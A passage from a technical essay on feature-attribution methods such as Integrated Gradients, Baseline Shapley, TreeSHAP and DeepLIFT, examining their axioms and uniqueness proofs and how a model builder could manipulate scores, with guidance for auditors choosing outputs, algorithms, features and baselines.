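Both methods satisfy the five common axioms when the axioms are stated about the model. Symmetry does not force equal scores here, because swapping the features turns $x_1x_2^2$ into $x_2x_1^2$, a different function. But the swap leaves $v$ unchanged, so the Shapley value must give both features the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry once features can vary continuously.

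Integrated Gradients divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this equitable. If one feature has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1, the first gets 100/101 of the credit, whereas the Shapley value's equal split seems naive to them. The argument is weaker when a builder may be gaming the scores. If both features can only be 0 or 1, then $x_1 x_2^k$ has the same output as $x_1 x_2$ for any positive exponent $k$. Integrated Gradients gives $\left(\tfrac{1}{k+1}, \tfrac{k}{k+1}\right)$, so a builder can cut the score of feature 1 from 0.5 to 0.01 by using $k = 99$. The Shapley value stays at $(1/2, 1/2)$.

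### Averages of monotone paths

Adding one axiom to the common ones lets us describe every method that satisfies them all. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) calls this axiom non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative scores for any feature when moving any feature from its baseline value toward its actual value never lowers the output, wherever the other features lie between their own baseline and actual values.

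A path from the baseline to the explained input is monotone if no feature ever reverses direction along it. For a fixed baseline and continuously differentiable models, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods:

$$\phi_i(F, x) = \int \phi_i^{\gamma}(F, x)\, d\mu(\gamma).$$

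Here $\phi_i^\gamma$ is the score from the single path $\gamma$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. Integrated Gradients puts all the probability on the straight line. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, gives probability $1/d!$ to each path that changes the features one at a time.

For $x_1x_2^2$, changing feature 1 first gives the scores $(0,1)$, and changing feature 2 first gives $(1,0)$. Weighted averages of these scores produce every split in between. The four axioms therefore fix the total and rule out negative scores in this example, but they do not determine how to divide the credit between the two features.

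The distribution $\mu$ can depend on the baseline and the input being explained, but it must be the same for every model. This matters to an auditor because it prevents the model's builder from influencing the choice of paths. Some newer methods, such as Guided Integrated Gradients, adapt the path to the model's gradients to reduce noise. Such a method can still satisfy completeness, dummy and non-decreasing positivity, but it generally violates linearity. It also lets the builder influence which inputs the method uses.

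Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate the theorem for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. This class includes networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not networks with ReLU or max functions, which have kinks where the derivative jumps. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the theorem to feed-forward networks made of analytic layers plus ReLU and max, provided that the method is defined for the network and almost every path that $\mu$ selects spends no time on the kinks. The method then uses the same distribution of paths as it does for smooth models.

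The kinks take up zero volume, but so does a path, and a path can run along a kink for its whole length. This can break the dummy axiom in practice. Consider a network that computes

$$x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

This equals $x_1$ for every input, so feature 2 is globally inert. Common deep-learning software treats the derivative of ReLU at 0 as 0. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the input to both ReLUs is 0, so the software counts only the derivative of the first term and returns Integrated Gradients scores of $(0,1)$. The correct scores are $(1,0)$. The builder has moved all the credit to an inert feature by rewriting the code. In the running example every record has $x_1 = x_2$, so the line between any two different records has this problem. An auditor can avoid it by moving the baseline slightly off that line, or by using Baseline Shapley, which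 needs only outputs.

### Why the 2017 uniqueness claim failed

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients with a two-step argument for its uniqueness, but neither step holds as stated. They claimed that only path methods satisfy weak implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, could satisfy the same axioms, so they claimed uniqueness only among methods with a single path.

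The claim about path methods came from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing, where several parties divide the cost of a joint project. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem does not apply to feature attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with $F = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, and finally to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 as feature 1 changes, and falls by 1 as feature 2 returns to 0. The scores are $(1,-1)$, even though feature 2 has the same value in the baseline and the explained input. This method satisfies all four axioms in the 2017 claim, but no average of monotone paths can produce a negative score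 here. On $x_1x_2^2$, another of their looping paths gives $(-2/3, 5/3)$.

Non-decreasing positivity excludes such methods. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the other axioms, without it, allow only averages of paths (monotone or not) or other methods as well.

In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) found the problem with the symmetry step. The axiom applies to two features only if they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the explained input. Otherwise, the path can bend. Their counterexample bends the straight line between $p$ and $q$ by an amount proportional to $(p_1 - p_2)^2 + (q_1 - q_2)^2$, which is zero exactly when the axiom applies.

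For example, let $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1, 0.5)$. Integrated Gradients divides the output of 0.5 equally, as $(0.25, 0.25)$. Lerma and Lucas's path has coordinates $\tfrac34 t + \tfrac14 t^2$ and $\tfrac14 t + \tfrac14 t^2$, and gives about $(0.23, 0.27)$. They call their construction artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. But the counterexample shows how little the axiom requires, because most pairs of features in a real record do not match in this way.

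Lerma and Lucas also corrected the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed that the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function meets that condition and rises from 0 to 1, yet its derivative is zero at almost every point, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas show that completeness holds if the model's slope is bounded and the model is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

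### Axioms that single out one method

Getting a unique method requires adding less common axioms. Affine scale invariance is the easiest of these to defend. If a developer converts a temperature feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the scores should stay the same.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry. They rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its actual value is 1. Since all the features now start and end at the same values, symmetry forces them to move together. Undoing the rescaling gives a straight line from the baseline to the input, which is the path Integrated Gradients uses.

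Their other three characterizations do not assume a single path. The table lists all four, along with the corresponding result for Baseline Shapley.

| Method | Assumptions that single it out |
| --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | Single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Integrated Gradients | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
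| Integrated Gradients | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Integrated Gradients | Credit for products of powers in proportion to the exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |
| Baseline Shapley | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity |

Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. It requires scores proportional to the feature values, such as the 5:1 ratio for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$. This is reasonable if the features are dollars that different people invested in the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less clearly reasonable for a model, where the sum might combine age with income.

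Symmetric monotonicity compares features across models. If the derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ is never larger than the derivative of $G$ with respect to feature $j$, anywhere between the baseline and the explained input, then

$$\frac{\phi_i(F,x)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{\phi_j(G,x)}{x_j - x'_j}.$$

This version of the uniqueness theorem requires a feature that equals its baseline value to score zero, and it covers analytic models. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the condition using small finite changes instead of derivatives. The characterization by exponents also covers analytic models. It fixes the scores for products such as $(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2$ and extends them to other analytic models through their Taylor series around the baseline.

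Sundararajan and Najmi derived the uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley from a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Hervé Moulin. They rewrote each attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in this step. For a model with one feature, the score $f(x') - f(x)$ satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance but gives negative cost shares. Adding the non-decreasing positivity axiom closes the gap. Sundararajan and Najmi left completeness out of their final list, but it is also necessary, because doubled Baseline Shapley scores would satisfy all the other axioms.

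Demand monotonicity separates Baseline Shapley from Integrated Gradients. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising that feature in the explained input must not lower its score. Integrated Gradients violates this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. At $(0.9, 1)$, feature 1 is smaller along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so the scores are $(0.9, 0)$. At $(1.1, 1)$, feature 2 is smaller and the scores are $(0, 1)$, so a small increase in feature 1 lowers its score from 0.9 to 0. The Baseline Shapley scores change from $(0.45, 0.45)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. An auditor who uses Integrated Gradients on a network with ReLU or max functions should therefore check whether nearby inputs get similar scores.

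Sarpong and Commey conclude that having several derivations of the same straight-line path strengthens the case for Integrated Gradients, but caution that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That caution is too strong, because three of the characterizations derive the path from axioms. Those axioms still reflect a preference about how to divide credit, though, and someone who prefers demand monotonicity will get a different method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that there is a single best method.

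### Whether the axioms are worth keeping

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the whole approach. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equals a simple gradient rule plus a remainder. The rule multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's change from its baseline value. For twice-differentiable models whose features lie between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most

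$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the model curves, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. If the model is nearly linear, the remainder is small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau worry that all such methods may share the gradient rule's known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images whatever the model does.

The bound is too loose to support that worry for models that are far from linear. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the gradient rule gives $(1,2)$, which adds up to 3 although the output changes by 1. With Baseline Shapley, $L$ is 2 and $M$ is about 3.2, so the bound allows a remainder of about 6.5, several times larger than the change in output to be divided.

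Integrated Gradients does not meet the theorem's conditions, because no finite $L$ works for it. Adding the ripple $\varepsilon \sin\big((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon\big)$ to a model changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$, but on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the ripple's partial derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1. Adding it therefore shifts one unit of credit from feature 2 to feature 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The axioms do not prevent this, since a model with the ripple does use both features.

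The best reply to Taimeskhanov and Garreau is that their alternative can give a globally inert feature more credit than the only feature the model uses. They keep linearity, choose scores for models that output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and build the scores for other models from those. In their main two-feature example, each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other varies evenly from 0 to 1. For the model $x_1$, feature 1 scores $x_1$ and feature 2 scores 1/2, so at $x_1 = 0.2$ the inert feature gets more than twice the credit of feature 1. Subtracting the average output from every score would fix this example, but their framework doesn't require it.

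The complaint that the axioms lack a deeper justification may be fair if the aim is to find the one true explanation of a prediction, but an auditor has a narrower aim. She needs properties that hold for any model the builder submits, and dropping the dummy axiom would give up the most useful one.

### The box between baseline and explained input

Path methods give zero attribution to a feature that never affects the model's output, no matter who built the model, because the derivative with respect to that feature is zero along every path. Averaging over baselines preserves this guarantee, so it also holds when Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley scores are averaged over baselines drawn from the data. The Baseline Shapley version is called marginal attribution. A builder who wants a feature to receive credit must therefore make the model use it somewhere.

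The path theorem also limits where the model's behavior can affect the scores. The inputs in which every feature lies between its baseline value and its actual value form a box, with the baseline and the explained input at opposite corners. A monotone path never leaves this box, so what the model does outside it cannot affect the scores.

Two of the axioms, linearity and non-decreasing positivity, are enough to show that models with equal outputs throughout the box get equal scores. Suppose $F$ and $G$ are two such models. Then $F - G$ is zero throughout the box, so it never decreases on the way from the baseline to the explained input, and by non-decreasing positivity none of its scores is negative. The same holds for $G - F$. By linearity, the scores of $G - F$ are the negatives of those of $F - G$, so all of them must be zero, and $F$ and $G$ get equal scores.

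Suppose the baseline applicant earns \$40,000 with \$10,000 of debt, and the applicant in question earns \$60,000 with \$5,000 of debt. The builder cannot change this applicant's scores by altering how the model treats people who earn \$200,000. With many reference records, each record has its own box, and the builder can affect the scores by changing the model inside any of these boxes.

However, none of the axioms in these theorems depends on the data distribution, so they treat a box full of realistic inputs the same as a box with almost none. For a photograph and a black baseline, the box contains every image in which no pixel is brighter than in the photograph. Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph. Baseline Shapley uses mosaics of original and black pixels, and Sundararajan and Najmi consider these mosaics less realistic than the dimmed copies. Sundararajan and colleagues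 had already speculated that combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort the scores.

In the running example, the box from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ contains no real records except at those two corners. The Baseline Shapley scores are $(1+a-b)/2$ and $(1-a+b)/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs at the other two corners. The builder can choose $a - b$ to produce any pair of scores that adds up to 1.

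Picking a different path does not help here, since every path between the two records leaves the data immediately. Where the data do connect the baseline to the explained input, there may be a path that stays close to them. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that the axioms determine the formula once the path is fixed, so only the path is left to choose.

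## Checking implementation invariance: when two models count as the same

The uniqueness theorems treat a model as a mathematical function, but attribution software works on a stored model with particular splits or weights. Many stored models compute the same function. A builder could therefore try to change the attributions by rewriting a model's internals, which no test of its outputs can reveal. Weak implementation invariance prevents such a rewrite from changing the attributions.

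Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the axiom with accidental differences between models in mind. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights. Several popular methods violate the axiom even in that case, and someone building a model to mislead can exploit this.

### Decision trees

TreeSHAP is a family of fast algorithms that compute Shapley values for decision trees. The path-dependent version needs no reference data because the tree stores the share of training records that went down each branch. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch for that feature's value. Where the feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the stored shares.

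*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) gives an example of two trees that compute the same function but get different rankings. The function has two features and these outputs:

| Region | Share of records | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | 0.01 | 2.03 |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | 0.27 | 1 |
| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | 0.39 | 2 |

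Tree A splits on feature 2 first, and tree B splits on feature 1 first. Take an explained input in the third region. The output there is 1 and the average output is 1.74, so the scores must add up to −0.74. If only feature 2 is known, tree A follows the branch for $x_2 > 0$ and averages within it:

$$v_A(\{2\}) = \frac{0.27 \cdot 1 + 0.39 \cdot 2}{0.66} \approx 1.59.$$

Tree B has to average over both branches of its first split, and gets a different value:

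$$v_B(\{2\}) = 0.60 \cdot 1 + 0.40 \cdot 2 = 1.40.$$

The same thing happens with feature 1, and the ranking of the two features reverses:

| | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal attribution, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |

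The algorithm mixes two value functions. In this example, it applies the conditional rule to whichever feature the tree splits on first and the marginal rule to the other. The two rules agree if the features are independent, so the problem only appears when they are correlated.

The reversal affects 27% of the records, and ordinary training can cause it. Training algorithms often choose the split that leaves the least variance, and here both first splits leave about 0.16. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent TreeSHAP can stay wrong even with unlimited data. They note that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for training tree models, use it.

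A builder who wants to cheat can add a useless split. In the running example, the model $x_1$ needs only one split, on feature 1, and path-dependent TreeSHAP then gives the correct marginal scores of $(1/2, 0)$ at $(1,1)$. If the tree instead splits on feature 2 first and then on feature 1 in both branches, its outputs stay the same. But all the training records with $x_2 = 1$ also have $x_1 = 1$, so $v(\{2\})$ rises from 1/2 to 1 and the scores become $(1/4, 1/4)$. Half the credit has moved to feature 2, which never affects the output. The algorithm guarantees a zero score only to features that the tree never splits on, which is weaker than the dummy axiom.

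The builder could also edit the stored shares, which affect the scores but not the predictions. In the one-split tree, changing the stored share of records with $x_1 = 1$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts feature 1's score from 0.5 to 0.01.

Some related algorithms have the same fault. One variant stops at the first split on a missing feature and uses the average output stored there. Suppose four quadrants are equally likely, and the model outputs 1 in the quadrant $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ and 0 elsewhere. In that quadrant, this variant gives attributions of $(0.5, 0.25)$ if the tree splits on feature 1 first and $(0.25, 0.5)$ if it splits on feature 2 first. So its scores can depend on the tree's structure even when the features are independent. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal attributions from a set of reference records, so its scores depend only on the model's outputs.

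### Neural networks

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass credit backward through a network, one layer at a time. At each unit, DeepLIFT takes the change in the unit's output between the baseline and the explained input, and divides it by the change in the unit's input. This ratio takes the place of a derivative. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both methods violate weak invariance, using these two networks:

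$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two expressions are identical when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when $x_1$ is less than 1, so the networks compute the same function.

Both networks output 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 1 at the explained input $(3,1)$. In network A, feature 1 contributes 3 to the outer ReLU and feature 2 contributes −1. That ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions and returns $(1.5, -0.5)$. In network B, the inner ReLU outputs 0 until $x_1$ exceeds 1, so feature 1 contributes only 2, while feature 2 still contributes −1. The outer ReLU passes these contributions on unchanged, so DeepLIFT returns $(2, -1)$. Integrated Gradients returns $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks.

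The failure arises when several features feed into the same unit, because the scaling of their contributions then depends on where the network's kinks are. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for ratios of finite changes. But the rule does hold for the formula they give, because it has only one intermediate quantity and the changes cancel.

A builder can use this to move any amount of credit between features. The network $A - B$ outputs 0 for every input, but its DeepLIFT scores at $(3,1)$ are $(-0.5, 0.5)$. For the model $x_1$, DeepLIFT correctly gives $(3, 0)$. If the builder replaces that model with $x_1 + 6(A - B)$, no output changes, but the scores become $(0, 3)$, which gives all the credit to $x_2$, a feature that has no effect on the output.

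### The output being explained

Even a method that satisfies weak invariance can give different scores to two classifiers that users cannot tell apart. A classifier with several classes usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{z_i}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount can be any function of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a builder can therefore change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities or the training loss.

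A two-class classifier has the logits $(x_1,\ 0)$. Adding $5x_2$ to both gives a second classifier with the logits $(x_1 + 5x_2,\ 5x_2)$. Both give the first class probability $1/(1 + e^{-x_1})$, which does not depend on feature 2. But if an auditor applies Integrated Gradients to the first logit, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, she gets $(1, 0)$ for the first classifier and $(1, 5)$ for the second, so most of the credit in the second goes to a feature with no effect on the probabilities. Baseline Shapley gives the same scores.

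This example violates no axiom. The functions being explained, $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$, have different outputs, so implementation invariance does not apply. Feature 2 affects the second function, so the dummy axiom does not apply either. Completeness holds because the first logit rises by 6. Linearity helps the builder because it guarantees that adding a function to the logit adds that function's scores to the attribution. The builder can also make every score for the first logit zero by subtracting $x_1$ from both logits, which gives $(0,\ -x_1)$ and leaves the first logit constant.

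Explaining the probability fixes this. All three classifiers have the same probability function, so weak invariance gives them equal scores, and the dummy axiom gives feature 2 a score of zero. The logarithm of the probability and the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ also work, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't change them. The table shows the Integrated Gradients scores for each choice.

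| Output explained | Logits $(x_1,\ 0)$ | Logits $(x_1 + 5x_2,\ 5x_2)$ | Logits $(0,\ -x_1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Probability | (0.23, 0) | (0.23, 0) | (0.23, 0) |
| Log-probability | (0.38, 0) | (0.38, 0) | (0.38, 0) |
| Log-odds | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The drawback of probabilities is that they flatten out near 0 and 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the gradient of a probability depends on the gradients of the logits:

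$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x},$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. With two classes, this is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. For a prediction made with 99.9% confidence, the factor is about 0.001, so a method that uses only the gradient at the explained input gives almost no credit to anything. Lerma and Lucas conclude that such methods may do better with logits, but that Integrated Gradients should use probabilities, because it adds up gradients along the whole path.

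They also suggest the log-probability as a third option, though it seldom made a noticeable difference in their preliminary tests. It still flattens for confident predictions because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$. The log-odds do not flatten, but they have no upper limit. A builder who raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999999 on some rare input raises the log-odds there from 4.6 to 13.8, which can shift the scores of other inputs, whereas the probability barely moves. The probability is therefore the better default for an auditor who distrusts the builder.

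Logits remain a common choice of output to explain. Sarpong and Commey, for example, use the logit for multi-class models. Explaining the logit is harmless for a two-class classifier with a single logit, because that logit is the log-odds.

The same issue arises when people see only a decision, such as "approve" or "refuse". Suppose a lender approves an applicant whenever the model's output is above 0.5, and both features are 0 or 1. The models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 0.3x_2$ lead to the same decision for every applicant, but feature 2 gets some credit only in the second. An auditor who wants to explain the decisions has to attribute the decision rather than the model's output. She can do that with Shapley values but not with Integrated Gradients, because a decision changes in jumps.

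### The encoding of the inputs

Builders also choose how to turn raw records into numbers. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixels coded between 0 and 1. They then made a second network for pixels coded between −1 and 0, with the same weights but with the constants in the first layer adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks give the same output for every image, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave them different attributions, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input also gave the two networks different attributions.

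Using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline solved the problem for this shift, but it did not help when Kindermans and colleagues shifted each pixel by a different amount, in the pattern of a checkered box. The pattern then appeared in the attributions for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried.

Shifting a feature's stored values can greatly change its score. In the model $x_1 + 0.01x_2$, with a baseline of zeros, feature 2 scores 0.01 at $(1,1)$. The builder could store feature 2 with 1,000 added to it and subtract 10 from the output to compensate. The same person would then have a stored value of 1,001, and feature 2 would score 10.01. A feature that never affects the output would still score zero, but this nearly irrelevant one would now dominate. Moving feature 2's baseline from 0 to 1,000 would restore the original score.

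Implementation invariance does not forbid any of this. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the axiom compares two models under one shared explanation setup, and here the baseline refers to different things in the two setups.

Categorical features cause a different problem. Developers often replace a feature such as housing status with one column per category, each holding 0 or 1, and then add up the columns' Shapley values to get a score for the original feature. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* calls this a common misconception. Suppose the baseline applicant rents and has $x_2 = 0$, the explained applicant owns a home and has $x_2 = 1$, and the model outputs 1 only for owners with $x_2 = 1$. With housing as a single feature, Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. With separate columns for renting and owning, the builder can write the same model as

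$$x_{\text{own}}\,(1 - x_{\text{rent}})\,x_2.$$

The output is now 1 only if all three columns have changed, so each gets 1/3. Housing's two columns get 2/3 in total, and feature 2's score has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. If the builder stored housing in nine identical columns and multiplied them all together, feature 2's score would drop to 1/10.

The remedy is the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which each group's columns stay together. Its scores, summed within each group, are 1/2 for housing and 1/2 for feature 2, as in the original model.

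### The inputs on which models must agree

Weak invariance requires a method to give the same scores to models that agree on every possible input, but for some models it is unclear which inputs are possible. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^{99}$ agree whenever both features are 0 or 1, but Integrated Gradients gives them different scores. It therefore satisfies weak invariance only if fractional values also count as possible inputs.

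The problem also arises in models that convert each discrete value into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, as language models do with words. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) study models of genetic data in which each feature is 0, 1 or 2 (*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*). These models have no embedding for 0.5, so a path method has to move between embeddings instead of feature values. Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore loses implementation invariance, as other methods that work on embeddings do. Two networks can give identical outputs for all real genotypes and still get different attributions if their embeddings differ. Shapley values avoid this because they evaluate the model only at values the features can take.

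The strong form of the axiom covers models that agree on the data support, even if they differ elsewhere. Lin and colleagues show that for removal-based methods, the rule for filling in missing features determines which form holds. All three common rules satisfy the weak form, but only the conditional rule satisfies the strong form, because it never evaluates the model outside the support. The result covers Shapley values and several other ways of combining the outputs. They also bound how much the scores can change if two models nearly agree.

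| Method | Weak form | Strong form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No | No |
| DeepLIFT, LRP and Deep SHAP | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, if in-between values count as inputs | No |
| Baseline Shapley and marginal attribution | Yes | No |
| Conditional attribution | Yes | Yes |

In the running example, the marginal attribution at $(1,1)$ is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4},$$

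so it depends on the builder's choice of $a$ and $b$. The conditional attribution is $(1/4, 1/4)$ for any $a$ and $b$. This is full protection against changes off the support, but it comes at the cost of the dummy axiom.

The protection can also fail in practice. Lin and colleagues assume that the conditional averages are exact, but practitioners have to estimate them, and an estimate that uses unrealistic inputs brings back the dependence on $a$ and $b$.

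Implementation invariance does not guarantee that models with merely similar predictions get the same attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models with equivalent predictions often get different attributions, and that how much they differ depends largely on whether the models are trees, linear models or neural networks. A builder with several equally accurate models can therefore submit the one with the most convenient attributions, without tampering with anything.

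### What to fix before the audit

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that studies should report alongside their attributions. A builder with a stake in the result could still try many settings and report the one that looks best, so an auditor should settle three things before she sees any scores.

She should first choose the output and the class it refers to. The probability is usually suitable, or the decision if only the decision affects people. If the builder provides only logits for a multi-class model, she can apply softmax herself.

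The auditor should also name the exact algorithm, not just "TreeSHAP", because the path-dependent and interventional versions can rank features differently. In the SHAP package, the `feature_perturbation` setting selects the version. The interventional version needs a set of reference records, which she should choose herself. For any fast algorithm, she can recompute a few scores from the model's outputs alone and check that they match.

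Finally, she should define the features and the baseline in terms of the original records, with income in dollars, for example, and housing status as a single feature. She can then run both the baseline and the input being explained through the builder's preprocessing, and treat the columns that come from one original feature as a group.

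## Checking where the method queries the model: off-distribution inputs and baselines

After choosing the output, the algorithm and the features, an auditor still has to run the model on inputs, many of which may never occur in practice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that marginal methods cannot avoid this. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others, replacing one of the three with a value from another record will almost always break that relationship. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs on them are still used to compute the scores.

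In an honest model, those outputs are just poor extrapolations. A builder who wants to mislead can choose them.

### The running example, solved

In the running example, the outputs on inputs that never occur are $a = h(1,0)$ and $b = h(0,1)$. For the explained input $(1,1)$, the marginal rule gives

$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = \frac{1+a}{2}, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

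The two-feature Shapley formula then gives the scores stated earlier:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\cdot\frac{a}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{1-b}{2} = \frac{1+a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1+b-a}{4}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Globally inert feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | Feature 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Feature 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | None |
| 9 | 0 | 5/2 | −2 | None |

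All four models make the same prediction for every real record. Completeness requires only that the scores sum to 1/2. Infinitely many models agree on the real data, but the dummy axiom constrains only the two in the first two rows, and the builder decides whether to submit one of those.

Explaining more records would not expose the problem. The scores at $(0,0)$ are the same with their signs reversed, so the explanations look consistent with each other.

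Bounded outputs help a little. If $h$ is a probability, $a$ and $b$ must lie between 0 and 1, and both scores at $(1,1)$ stay between 0 and 1/2. These bounds rule out the last row of the table, but the builder can still move all the credit from one feature to the other.

### Similar predictions, different attributions

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove general results of this kind in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They show that whether similar models get similar attributions depends on how one measures similarity.

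One measure is the root-mean-square difference between the models' outputs over the data, which is what a test set estimates. The other takes the same average over the kind of inputs that the marginal rule queries, using the distribution

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq N} P_S \otimes P_{\bar S}.$$

The term $P_S \otimes P_{\bar S}$ means taking the features in $S$ from one random record and the rest from another. In the running example, $\tilde P$ gives a probability of 1/4 to the two inputs that never occur.

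Under the second measure, marginal attribution is stable, meaning that a feature's scores change by at most a constant times the change in the model. For Shapley values, the constant in the theorem is 2 with two features but about 105 with twenty, so the guarantee is weak for models with many features.

Under the first measure, there may be no guarantee. If the marginal rule queries inputs with zero probability in the data, two models can agree on all the data and still get different scores, as in the running example. Miroshnikov and colleagues call the attribution ill-posed in this case, because the model's behavior on the data does not determine it.

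Even if every queried input has some chance of occurring, the scores can change by an arbitrarily large multiple of the change in predictions. For the Shapley value, this happens if two features $i$ and $j$ satisfy

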